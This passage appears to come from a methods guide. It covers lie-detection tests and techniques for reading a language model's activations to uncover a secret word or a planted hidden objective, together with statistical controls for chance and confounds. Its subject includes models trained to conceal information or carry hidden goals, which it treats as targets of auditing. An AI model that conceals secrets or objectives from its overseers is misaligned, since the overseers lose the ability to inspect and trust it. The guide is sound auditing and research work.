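In one experiment in their collection, informed people were on average 27.7 milliseconds slower on the relevant item, and in another they were 27.4 milliseconds slower. Despite these similar averages, the second experiment separated informed from uninformed people better. Its scores were less spread out in both groups, and the formula gives it an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the first.

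On average, though, simulation doesn't seem to have inflated the P300 results much. Knappe and colleagues found a $d^*$ of 1.61 in studies with real uninformed groups and 1.56 in studies without. Lukács and Specker report that their improved simulation came very close to the real data. That simulation may be good enough for comparing two versions of a test, but checking whether a new list of items is fair requires real uninformed people.

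The remedy is to recruit enough uninformed people. In *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test*, Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014) tested 12 people on things they had actually done and 12 others who saw only items unrelated to their own activities, and told the two groups apart perfectly. This design is closer to real life than a rehearsed mock crime, but even a test with a 22% false-alarm rate would clear all 12 uninformed people about one time in twenty.

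### A test with no chance level to calculate

The Comparison Question Test is much more common in American policing. According to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), the examiner usually asks roughly three questions about the crime and three comparison questions, designed so that everyone will lie or at least feel unsure. The examiner expects a guilty person to respond more to the crime questions and an innocent person to respond more to the comparison questions. The result is truthful, deceptive or inconclusive.

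An innocent man has more reason to worry about the crime question than about the question paired with it, because only the crime question can send him to prison. If the two kinds of question were interchangeable to him, he would have a one in eight chance of failing the test by responding more to the crime question in all three pairs. His actual chance depends on how much each question worries him, which the number and wording of the questions do not determine. Researchers can learn the false-alarm rate only by testing innocent people in realistic conditions.

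Honts and colleagues make the strongest case for the test. They collected 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions and correlated the results with the truth, counting an inconclusive result as halfway between truthful and deceptive. The average correlation was 0.69. In 11 studies near the middle of the range, 86% of the conclusive decisions were correct. They also checked for missing small studies with weak results and found no sign of publication bias.

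Charles Honts and Mark Handler have professional interests in the outcome. Both are licensed polygraph examiners who conduct examinations and act as expert witnesses. Handler also edits a polygraph journal, and the paper lists his affiliation as Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement discloses all of these interests except the Converus affiliation. Their co-author, Steven Thurber, reported no conflicts. Academic critics have commitments too. Gershon Ben-Shakhar, a prominent opponent of the comparison question test, wrote *Current Research* and much of the research supporting the Concealed Information Test.

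The National Academies committee reached a similar number in 2003 but trusted it less. The median AUC in its datasets was 0.86, and the middle half ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. The committee accepted that polygraph readings vary with deception in controlled situations, but judged these estimates "almost certainly higher" than the accuracy of real tests about specific incidents, because laboratory conditions vary less than real ones and the truth is hard to establish in field studies. It found the research on screening employees too limited to support any judgment.

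Honts and colleagues reply that the test did better in the field than in the laboratory (a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.64), and that accuracy rose with the participants' motivation. If artificial conditions inflated the test's accuracy, we would expect the opposite. They also point out that no field study has found as many false positives as true positives.

However, almost all of those field studies relied on confessions, and keeping only confessed cases can make even a worthless test look accurate, so the higher field figure doesn't settle the argument. Two field studies that established guilt from paired tests instead found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, which is some evidence against the confession explanation. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the paired-test method is also disputed and that the field research is weak.

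They criticize how some agencies use the test. In 2017 Honts analysed the FBI's policy, which included treating inconclusive results as signs of deception. Using government data, he estimated that 83% of innocent people who took the FBI's test would face interrogation.

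## Choose a way to read a language model's activations

In the Concealed Information Test, the examiner writes the list of possible answers, and the length of the list determines the chance level. Methods for reading a language model's activations differ in how much they limit the possible answers in advance. A linear probe gives a yes or no about one word that the researcher already suspects, a lens ranks every token in the model's vocabulary, and a verbalizer can produce any sentence. Methods with fewer limits can reveal secrets that nobody thought to look for, but how often they would seem to succeed by chance is harder to calculate.

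The "gold" model, which hints at its secret word but never writes it, is a good test case for all of the methods. Suppose a researcher demands the word and the model apologizes and says it can't reveal it. The researcher then copies the layer 32 activation, a list of numbers $h$, at the marker that opens the model's turn. Each method turns $h$ into a guess at the word.

### A probe for one word

A linear probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

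$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The researcher finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by fitting them to activations with known labels. The probe then outputs a single number, such as 0.93 for "gold". Probes are an old method, but they take little compute and are still widely used. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that each probe measures only one concept, which the researcher has to choose beforehand.

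The hard part of training a probe is getting labelled examples. Every activation from the "gold" model is a positive example, so the negative ones must come from elsewhere, such as a model trained on "moon". But the probe can then separate the two models by any difference that training left, including how they apologise. To distinguish the effect of the word from these other differences, the researcher needs several models for each word and should test the probe on models it wasn't fitted to.

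A probe can also learn to infer the answer itself. Suppose the activations encode only that the conversation is about something that is both a metal and a color. Given enough examples, the probe can learn that this combination means "gold", even if the model never made that inference.

Only a linear probe's accuracy on new examples is worth reporting. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and with that many, a probe can almost always separate up to 3,585 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

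### Ranking every word

Each layer of a language model reads a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table called the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which simply applies this final step early:

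$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The method needs no labels, training or earlier version of the model. Cywiński and colleagues used it to produce their ranking of words for the "gold" model. They say they picked that example for clarity, so it shows a good reading rather than a typical one.

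The logit lens assumes that the middle of the network stores a word in the same form as the end. This works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the missing translation. It measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one, then averages this effect over many texts:

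$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens again.

The averaging matters because a concept can push the model toward different words in different contexts. In "the opposite of hot is", the concept of heat makes the model more likely to say "cold". Across many texts, these special uses should mostly average out, leaving the general tendency to say "hot". The researchers used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, though as few as ten passages were enough to outperform the older lenses in their tests. The method needs no labels, but it requires full access to the model's weights.

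An earlier refinement, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's eventual prediction. This makes it poorly suited to finding secrets, because a model that is concealing something is not about to say it. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" and then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Applied to the "gold" model's refusal, a tuned lens would probably show the opening of the apology rather than the secret.

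The Jacobian lens should do better here. At layer 32, its list would probably resemble the logit lens's, with "gold" near the top, but it might also show the word at earlier layers. The researcher could calculate $J_\ell$ from the "gold" model or from the original Gemma. Using the original ensures that the translation contains nothing about the secret, but the translation may be slightly wrong for a model whose later layers have changed.

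With either lens, a reader who knows the answer may pick out the tokens that fit it. Cywiński and colleagues avoided this by giving the top 100 tokens to a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, which had one guess at the word and no access to the answer. Searching many layers makes the problem worse. When Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses, they counted a word as found if it ranked high enough at any layer. This rule is fair for comparing lenses if it is applied to all of them, but an auditor who uses it gives each wrong word many chances to appear.

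A word list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. If the user has just guessed "silver", that word may rank high, and the list doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from the secret. The basic Jacobian lens also can't name anything that takes more than one token. It can name "gold", which is a single token, but not "blackmail", which takes more than one in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. They have tried extensions for longer words and phrases, but say these could be improved.

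A researcher who can name some alternatives in advance can borrow the design of the Concealed Information Test. She writes down "gold" and nine other words that would fit the game equally well, and compares only their scores. If the lens has no information about the secret, "gold" should score highest about one time in ten. The same comparison on the original Gemma would show whether "gold" tends to score highly anyway.

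### Breaking an activation into features

Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, split an activation into a small number of recurring ingredients called features. Researchers train one on a large collection of activations to approximate each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f w_f$$

where each $w_f$ is a fixed list of numbers for feature $f$ and $a_f$ is how strongly that feature is active. The training penalises solutions that use many features at once, so most of the $a_f$ are zero. It requires no labels, but it is expensive, and afterwards somebody has to work out what each feature means.

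Cywiński and colleagues used a public autoencoder trained on the original Gemma, with ready-made descriptions of its features. Some features are active almost everywhere and reveal little, so the researchers ranked them by

$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right) \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $S$ is the set of positions they read and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one token in ten has its average strength multiplied by 2.3, while for one active on one token in 10,000 the multiplier is 9.2.

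For the refusal, the top feature concerned remorse and the third concerned valuable materials, particularly gold. The descriptions were not always reliable. The twelfth feature's description was about yellow fever and related viruses, but the tokens closest to the feature were all versions of "yellow", a useful clue that someone reading only the description would have missed. Tokens generally helped the researchers' guesser more than descriptions did.

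The same lists of fifty features also include platinum, copper and orange, so a hopeful reader could have found support for "platinum" if that had been the secret. An autoencoder will also miss the secret if it has no feature for it.

An autoencoder's training data can also produce a false success. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on the model with a planted objective from the blind auditing game. AI agents could uncover the objective with an autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant it, but not with one trained on text that excluded them. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary notes on a variant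 called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

### Asking another model

A verbalizer takes the activation as part of its input. The earliest version, Patchscopes (2024), requires no training. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The secret word is ?", inserts $h$ at the placeholder and has a model continue the text. If this works, the model continues with "gold".

The original Gemma is a better reader than the "gold" model if it can still interpret that model's activations, because it wasn't trained on the secret or trained to avoid writing it. The "gold" model has learned not to write the word "gold". When Cywiński and colleagues forced it to begin a reply with a promise to reveal what it was hiding, it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". They suspect that training had suppressed the English token.

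Models are not very good at answering questions about activations unless they are trained to do it. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which researchers train a model for this task. To get activations with known answers, they give the target model instructions. For example, if they tell it to talk like a pirate and record its activations during a conversation, they know the right answer to "What is the assistant's tone?"

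*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded this training to about a million examples. It added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the model is given activations and must predict up to twenty tokens that came before or after them. The prediction task needs no human labels, so it can use any text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

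The resulting activation oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question. At the oracle's layer 1, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ already at its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and discards its length. Multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then makes the added vector as long as the existing activation, so activations from different layers are added at a similar scale. A successful oracle asked about the "gold" model would say that the assistant is playing a guessing game and that the word is "gold". Karvonen and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar exchange for a model whose word is "tree".

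They train the oracle on activations from the model before anyone added the secret, so the oracle can't have learned "gold" from the altered model. This is a strength, but it also limits who can use the method this way. If a company's model picked up a secret during its original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

The question may prompt the answer. "What is the secret word?" implies that there is one, and a fluent model will probably give a word even when there isn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. They asked one oracle about a target model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

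Training an oracle to predict nearby text also trains it in text inversion, which is reconstructing text from activations. If the conversation already contains a hint, the oracle could reconstruct the hint and deduce the concealed information itself.

### Making the description rebuild the activation

Slava Chalnev and a team at Anthropic independently developed natural language autoencoders, which remove the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Anthropic's version, in which two language models work as a pair. A verbalizer turns the activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. The researchers train both to reduce the average squared error:

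$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where AR is the reconstructor. They report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer produces several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

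This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text from which the activations could still be reconstructed well. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. These summaries are part of the reason the descriptions can sound like a stream of thought. This first stage typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

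For the "gold" model, a good description might mention a guessing game, that the model is about to politely refuse, and a hidden word associated with precious metal, probably "gold". The method's main advantage is that nobody has to suspect any of this beforehand. It also requires the most computation of the options. Training on a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the method generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation.

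A high reconstruction score doesn't show that a particular statement in the description is true. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the words active in their lens account for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. If other models are similar, a description could omit the secret or get it wrong and still allow a good reconstruction.

False details are common. When the input was a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics. This is a problem when looking for a secret word, because a description is more likely to be right about a theme such as "precious metal" than about a specific word such as "gold".

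Two partial checks can help separate true claims in the descriptions from false ones. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the second pattern is too noisy to settle individual cases. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code between the two models.

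These accuracy checks used claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading the text. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be verified this way. If the input is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call the description false, because it could conceivably reflect the model's computation, though this is unlikely.

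If the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, its weights may already contain the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with such a copy, and when they audited the model with the planted objective, the copy's weights already contained knowledge of that objective. A verbalizer made from the "gold" model might likewise write "gold" whatever activation it received. An auditor might not mind, since this would still reveal the secret, but it would not be evidence that the word was in $h$. Giving the same verbalizer activations from the "moon" model would help show whether the word came from $h$ or from the verbalizer's own weights.

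### Controls for each method

Besides the controls in the table, every method needs the input-output baseline.

| Method | What could produce a false "gold" | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Other differences between the models; a link from clues to answer that the probe learned | Test on models not used for fitting; refit with shuffled labels |
| Logit lens | A reader who picks "gold" out of a long list; a word that the user has just mentioned | Fix the layer, position and scoring rule first; use a blind reader; repeat on the original model |
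| Jacobian lens | The same, plus a search across many layers | The same, counting every layer searched; compare with equally plausible words |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training text that contained the secret; generous reading of feature descriptions | Train it without that text; check descriptions against tokens; use a blind reader |
| Patchscopes | A leading prompt; a reader model that knows the word | Use a reader without the secret; insert activations from the "moon" model |
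| LatentQA and activation oracles | A leading question; a riddle solved from reconstructed hints | Fix several wordings first; ask about models with another secret or none; give the same question and the text to an ordinary model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Knowledge in the verbalizer's weights; invented details | Start from a model without the secret; insert activations from the "moon" model; check whether the claim recurs at nearby tokens |

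## Calculate chance and report accuracy against it

Any of these methods will sometimes name the right word by luck. When a decoder has to tell two secrets apart, it will score 50% on average even if it has learned nothing, and it may score much higher on a particular set of trials. An accuracy above 50% is therefore not enough to count as a success.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, measured how far classifiers can exceed chance when there is no real difference to detect. They generated 100 sets of random numbers, split each set at random into two classes and trained standard classifiers to tell the classes apart. With fewer than 100 samples, some classifiers reached 70% accuracy or more. With four classes, where chance is 25%, some reached 50%. Accuracy varied similarly when they classified brain activity that they had recorded from four epilepsy patients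 just before a stimulus and labelled by the event that came next.

A useless decoder scores 50% on average at any sample size, but its individual scores vary more when there are few trials. Someone tossing a coin 24 times will get 17 or more heads (71%) about three times in 100, so a few scores that high among 100 random datasets are not surprising. Combrisson and Jerbi confusingly describe 50% as a chance level that holds only for infinite samples.

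### The binomial test

Suppose a useless decoder guesses separately on each of $n$ trials and is right with probability $p$ each time. Its probability of getting at least $k$ right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

For a choice between two equally likely secrets, $p = 0.5$. With 40 trials, the formula gives a 7.7% chance of guessing 25 or more correctly and a 4.0% chance of guessing 26 or more. A researcher who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false success therefore needs at least 26 correct answers. The minimum is 59 for 100 trials and 527 for 1,000. With ten equally likely secrets, $p = 0.1$ and the minimum for 40 trials is eight.

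Combrisson and Jerbi provide a look-up table of these thresholds, but it is easy to misread because a decoder must exceed the listed figure, not just match it. For 40 trials the table lists 62.5%, which is exactly 25 correct, so a decoder needs at least 26.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a decoder is accurate. A decoder that gets 527 of 1,000 right passes, but an examiner who relied on it to judge a suspect would be wrong almost half the time. Researchers should report the accuracy next to the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a score at least that high.

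### Why cross-validated scores are not coin flips

The binomial test works when researchers train a decoder on one set of data and test it once on separate, independent trials. Often they don't have enough data for that, so they use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They then report the average accuracy.

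Any two of those ten decoders share most of their training data, so a chance pattern in that data that misleads one will probably mislead the others too. This violates the formula's assumption that the trials are independent.

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated 1,000 fMRI experiments in which brain activity was unrelated to the task. A valid test at the 5% level should have found a significant effect in about 5% of them. When the researchers counted each of 15 test blocks as one independent trial, the binomial test found an effect in none. When they tested every block ten times, pairing it with a different block each time, and counted 150 trials, the test found an effect in 16%. The repeated tests reused the same data, but the binomial test assumes that every trial is independent.

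How chance is calculated matters when the result is a diagnosis. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, reanalyzed a study of 16 people with severe brain damage. The patients heard four words repeatedly and had to count one of them silently while scalp electrodes recorded their brain responses. A patient who can do this is following an instruction, which is evidence of consciousness in someone who can't move or speak. With 14 trials and a 25% chance of guessing right, three patients passed the binomial test. Two had 7 correct, and one had 8. Someone guessing would get at least 7 correct 3.8% of the time. When the researchers used a permutation test instead, only one of the three still passed.

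The binomial test can also be stricter than the permutation test. In the same paper, the accuracy of brain scans in distinguishing people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people was significant under the permutation test but not under the binomial test.

### The permutation test

The permutation test finds out how well a useless decoder would do by making one, many times over, from the researchers' own data.

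1. Run the whole procedure with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that only luck connects them to the signal.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the training, every round of cross-validation and any choice of settings. Record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the true labels. If there are $k$ of them among $m$ shuffles, the p-value is

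$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the true labels, $p = 13/1000$, or 1.3%. The 1 added to both counts is for the true labelling, which is one of the arrangements that chance could have produced. Without it, a researcher could report a p-value of zero after trying a few shuffles.

Step 3 takes the most computing time, so researchers are tempted to shorten it. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (Valente, Castellanos and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that the only valid strategy was to rerun the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset. (MVPA, or multi-voxel pattern analysis, means decoding from patterns across many voxels.) Martin Hebart's teaching slides, *Statistics for MVPA*, list several invalid shortcuts, such as shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels. Shuffling only the test labels, for example,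 leaves the decoders unchanged, so the results don't reflect how much the scores would vary with different training.

Step 2 needs care when the data come in groups. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, and in many experiments they also share a label. A decoder that gets one scan right will usually get its neighbours right too. When Schreiber and Krekelberg shuffled the labels of individual scans, they broke up these runs of lucky and unlucky guesses. The shuffled scores then varied less than real scores do, so the test produced too many false successes. When they shuffled the labels of whole blocks, the rate of false successes was 5%, as intended.

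Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains ten models to keep a secret and ten without one, then records each model's activations on 100 prompts. She has 2,000 activations but only 20 models. Because all the activations from one model are affected by that model's training, she should shuffle the labels "secret" and "no secret" between models, not between individual activations.

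Shuffling by group can leave very few arrangements. Suppose an experiment has two conditions and four scanning runs, and each run provides one averaged scan per condition. Hebart warns against moving labels between runs, so the only permitted change is to swap the two labels within a run, which gives $2^4 = 16$ arrangements. Most classifiers score the same if every label is reversed, so at least two of the 16 will match the true score. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/16, or 12.5%, so even a perfectly accurate decoder could not pass at the 5% level. With six runs, the minimum is 2/64, or 3.1%.

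The number of test cases affects the p-value too. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, trained a classifier to distinguish 50 people with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people by the thickness of their cortex. Its accuracy stayed at about 71% whether they tested it on 10, 20 or 40 people at a time, but the p-value fell from 0.19 to 0.08 to 0.03.

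A small p-value rules out only luck. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how well the accuracy will generalize to new cases. It also doesn't rule out confounds. If the models with a secret also write longer replies, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with the secret, so a decoder that only measures length will still pass the test.

### How scoring rules move chance

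Chance accuracy isn't always 50% when there are two possible answers. *Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* describes a classifier for breast cancer data with an average accuracy of 72.7%. The classifier labeled every case positive, so its accuracy was the share of positive cases in the data, and its balanced accuracy was 50%.

Chance accuracy can also be higher than uniform odds when targets choose their own secrets. If a person asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 picks 7 in 30% of trials, a decoder that always answers "7" will be right 30% of the time. The fair baseline is therefore the 30% achieved by the best uninformed guess, not 10%.

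Extra guesses raise chance as well. A decoder that may name three different words out of ten has a 30% chance of including the right one. Some scoring rules are more generous than they look, because they give credit if any of a large number of outputs is right. A researcher might sample 32 answers from a verbalizer, or read 32 positions in a text, and count a success if the secret turns up once. With $N$ equally likely secrets and $m$ independent guesses, the probability of at least one hit is

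$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^m.$$

| Independent guesses | Chance with 10 possible secrets | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 32 | 97% | 28% | 3% |

So a decoder that finds the secret in 95% of cases, with ten labels and 32 guesses, may have found nothing at all.

Real outputs are rarely independent. A verbalizer that gives the same answer all 32 times has in effect made one guess, so its chance level is 10%. The true chance level usually lies between 10% and the figure for independent outputs. No formula will give it, but it is easy to measure if there are several targets with different secrets. The researcher scores all the outputs from the "moon" model as if the secret had been "gold", then does the same for every other mismatched pair. The average score is the chance level for this decoder under this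 scoring rule. It also accounts for a lenient grader. A grader who accepts "something precious" as a hit for "gold" will sometimes accept it when it came from the "moon" model, which raises the chance level.

### Picking one candidate out of a hundred

Free descriptions are hard to mark as right or wrong, so researchers often turn them into a multiple-choice test. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched more than 2,000 short videos. He trained a linear decoder to predict, from each scan, the numbers that a language model computes from captions of the video. For new videos, a program changed a sentence word by word until the sentence's numbers matched the prediction as closely as possible.

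Horikawa scored each description by comparing it with the captions of the correct video and 99 others chosen at random, then picking the closest match. Chance accuracy was 1%, and this method found the right video about half the time for all six people. That is about 36 of the 72 test videos, too many to be luck, since a guesser would get three or more right less than 4% of the time. When people recalled the videos with their eyes closed, accuracy was nearly 40% for those who were good at it.

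A decoder's accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidates it chooses from, so an accuracy figure means little unless that number is stated with it. If the similarity scores for right and wrong videos follow bell curves of equal width, a decoder that picks the right video out of 100 half the time would pick the right one out of two about 96% of the time.

The researcher's choice of wrong candidates also affects the score. A description that mentions a bird will match the correct bird video better than 99 random videos if few of them show birds, even if it gets the bird's action wrong. When Horikawa shuffled the words of his descriptions, they still identified the videos fairly well, which means much of the score came from having the right words in any order. The original order separated right from wrong videos better, which is evidence that the scans also carried information about who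 did what to whom. Wrong candidates that show the same objects in different roles would test this more directly.

### The best of many attempts

The p-values so far apply to a single decoder. As in the earlier example of twenty layers, 20 independent useless decoders have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) that at least one will pass at the 5% level. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on 100 two-way trials and about 65% on 40. A paper that reports only the best layer can therefore show a respectable accuracy for a useless decoder.

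The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each must pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This raises the thresholds from 26 to 30 out of 40, from 59 to 65 out of 100, and from 527 to 545 out of 1,000.

This is stricter than necessary when the attempts resemble each other. Neighbouring layers of a language model hold similar activations, so testing 20 layers gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. The permutation test can account for this. On each shuffle, the researcher searches all 20 layers again and records only the best score, then compares the best score from the unshuffled data with those. The researcher can instead choose the layer using only the training data, so that only one decoder is run on the test data. Horikawa chose among 42 language models this way.

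A third approach suits studies that report many results. Horikawa judged his descriptions by several measures of similarity in each of six people, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false successes among the results he called significant. The method puts the $m$ p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the expected share of false successes the researcher will accept. That result and all those before it count as significant. This works for mapping which layers carry a secret, where a few errors do little harm, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accuse someone.

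Testing many people also makes it more likely that someone will score well by luck. Even if the binomial test had been valid for the 16 brain-damaged patients, there would have been a 46% chance that at least one of them would get 7 of 14 right by guessing. Horikawa's "nearly 40%" accuracy for recalled videos has a milder form of this problem because it comes from the best of six people. Choosing the best of six couldn't raise accuracy from the 1% expected by chance to 40%, so the decoding is real, but the figure overstates what to expect from the next volunteer.

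All these corrections require an accurate count of the attempts, including every prompt, token position, question wording and grader tried, as well as every layer. Readers can't correct for a search that the paper doesn't mention.

### What a group result says about people

Brain researchers usually test several people and want to draw a conclusion about people in general. They commonly calculate one accuracy per person and use a t-test to check whether the average is above 50%. The t-test compares the average's distance from 50% with how much the individual scores vary. If the result is significant, the researchers often conclude that the brain region carries the information in people generally.

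Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a t-test showing average accuracy above 50% supports only the conclusion that some people's signals carry the information. They define a person's true accuracy as the average over endless repetitions of the experiment. A measured accuracy can fall below 50% through bad luck, but in an ordinary two-way test the true accuracy can't, because a signal can't carry less than no information. If a population's true accuracies average exactly 50%, everyone's must be exactly 50%. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average is 50% therefore rules out only the possibility that nobody's signal carries the information.

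The problem doesn't arise for a measure whose true value can be positive or negative. For example, a person's skin may really respond less to the murder weapon than to the other items. The average difference can then be zero even when individuals show large effects in opposite directions, and a significant positive average is evidence about the population as a whole.

Suppose a decoder is 80% accurate for four of 20 people and 50% accurate, which is chance, for the other 16. The average accuracy is 56%. With 100 trials each, the t-statistic will be about 2.0, above the 1.73 needed for significance. A paper could then report that the decoder works "across participants" even though it fails for 16 of the 20.

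Allefeld and colleagues found in simulations that the more people's brain responses differed from one another, the more easily the t-test on accuracies reached significance. A t-test on the brain responses themselves reached significance less easily as those differences grew, as it should if the aim is to find an effect that people have in common.

They recommend asking what proportion of people carry the information. A simple way is to test each person separately at the 5% level and count how many pass. If nobody carries the information, four or more of 20 people will pass only 1.6% of the time, so four passes support "some people carry it". To claim that more than half of people do, the researcher has to rule out a population in which exactly half do. Even if the test catches everyone who carries the information, a random person from that population passes with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times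 0.05 = 0.525$. By the binomial formula, the researcher then needs at least 15 passes out of 20.

Hebart accepts the argument but says that it is unclear how severe the problem is in practice and that tests of prevalence are less sensitive. These tests don't always need many people, though. If only half of a population carried the information, the probability that all six of Horikawa's participants would pass individually for the videos they watched is at most $0.525^6$, or 2.1%. If all six do pass, this supports a claim about "most people", provided that the six resemble a random sample. They were Japanese adults aged 22 to 38 who were willing to spend about 17 hours on the experiments, so the claim is safest for people like them.

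In tests on language models, each model counts as one subject, as each person does in a human study. A thousand prompts to one model can show that a decoder works on that model, but they count as only one case for a claim about models in general.

### Writing the result down

A reader should be able to check the chance level without hunting through an appendix. That requires the number of correct answers as well as the percentage, the number of candidates and guesses, what counts as an independent case, and how the researchers chose the decoder they are reporting. If the score comes from cross-validation, a permutation p-value should replace the binomial one, with a note of what the researchers shuffled and reran. For a decoder tested once on separate models, an invented example might read:

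"For each model, the decoder had one guess among ten equally common words. It named the right word for 14 of 40 models (35%; 95% confidence interval 21% to 52%), compared with 10% expected by chance (one-sided binomial p < 0.0001). All 40 models were built from the same base model, and none was used to train the decoder or choose its layer."

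## Remove leaks and confounds from the data

Luck is very unlikely to explain the 14 correct answers in that example, but the decoder could have relied on something other than the secret word. Suppose the researchers had taught the "gold" models their word in conversations about jewellery and the "moon" models theirs in conversations about astronomy. A decoder could learn to recognise the topic instead of the word. Held-out data can't reveal a flaw that is also in the training data, so the decoder would still name the right word for new models taught in the same way.

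### Photographs shown in blocks

In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues claimed they could tell what kind of object a person was looking at from an EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. Six people saw photographs of 40 kinds of object, 50 of each. A classifier identified the right kind 82.9% of the time from about half a second of recording, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

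The researchers showed the photographs in blocks of 50 of the same kind, with a blank screen for ten seconds between blocks. An EEG drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the photographs, such as changes in the skin's electrical potential. The researchers used some photographs from each block for training and others for testing, so the training data included recordings with the same label made within the same 25 seconds as each test recording. A classifier could therefore label test recordings correctly by using signs of when they were made.

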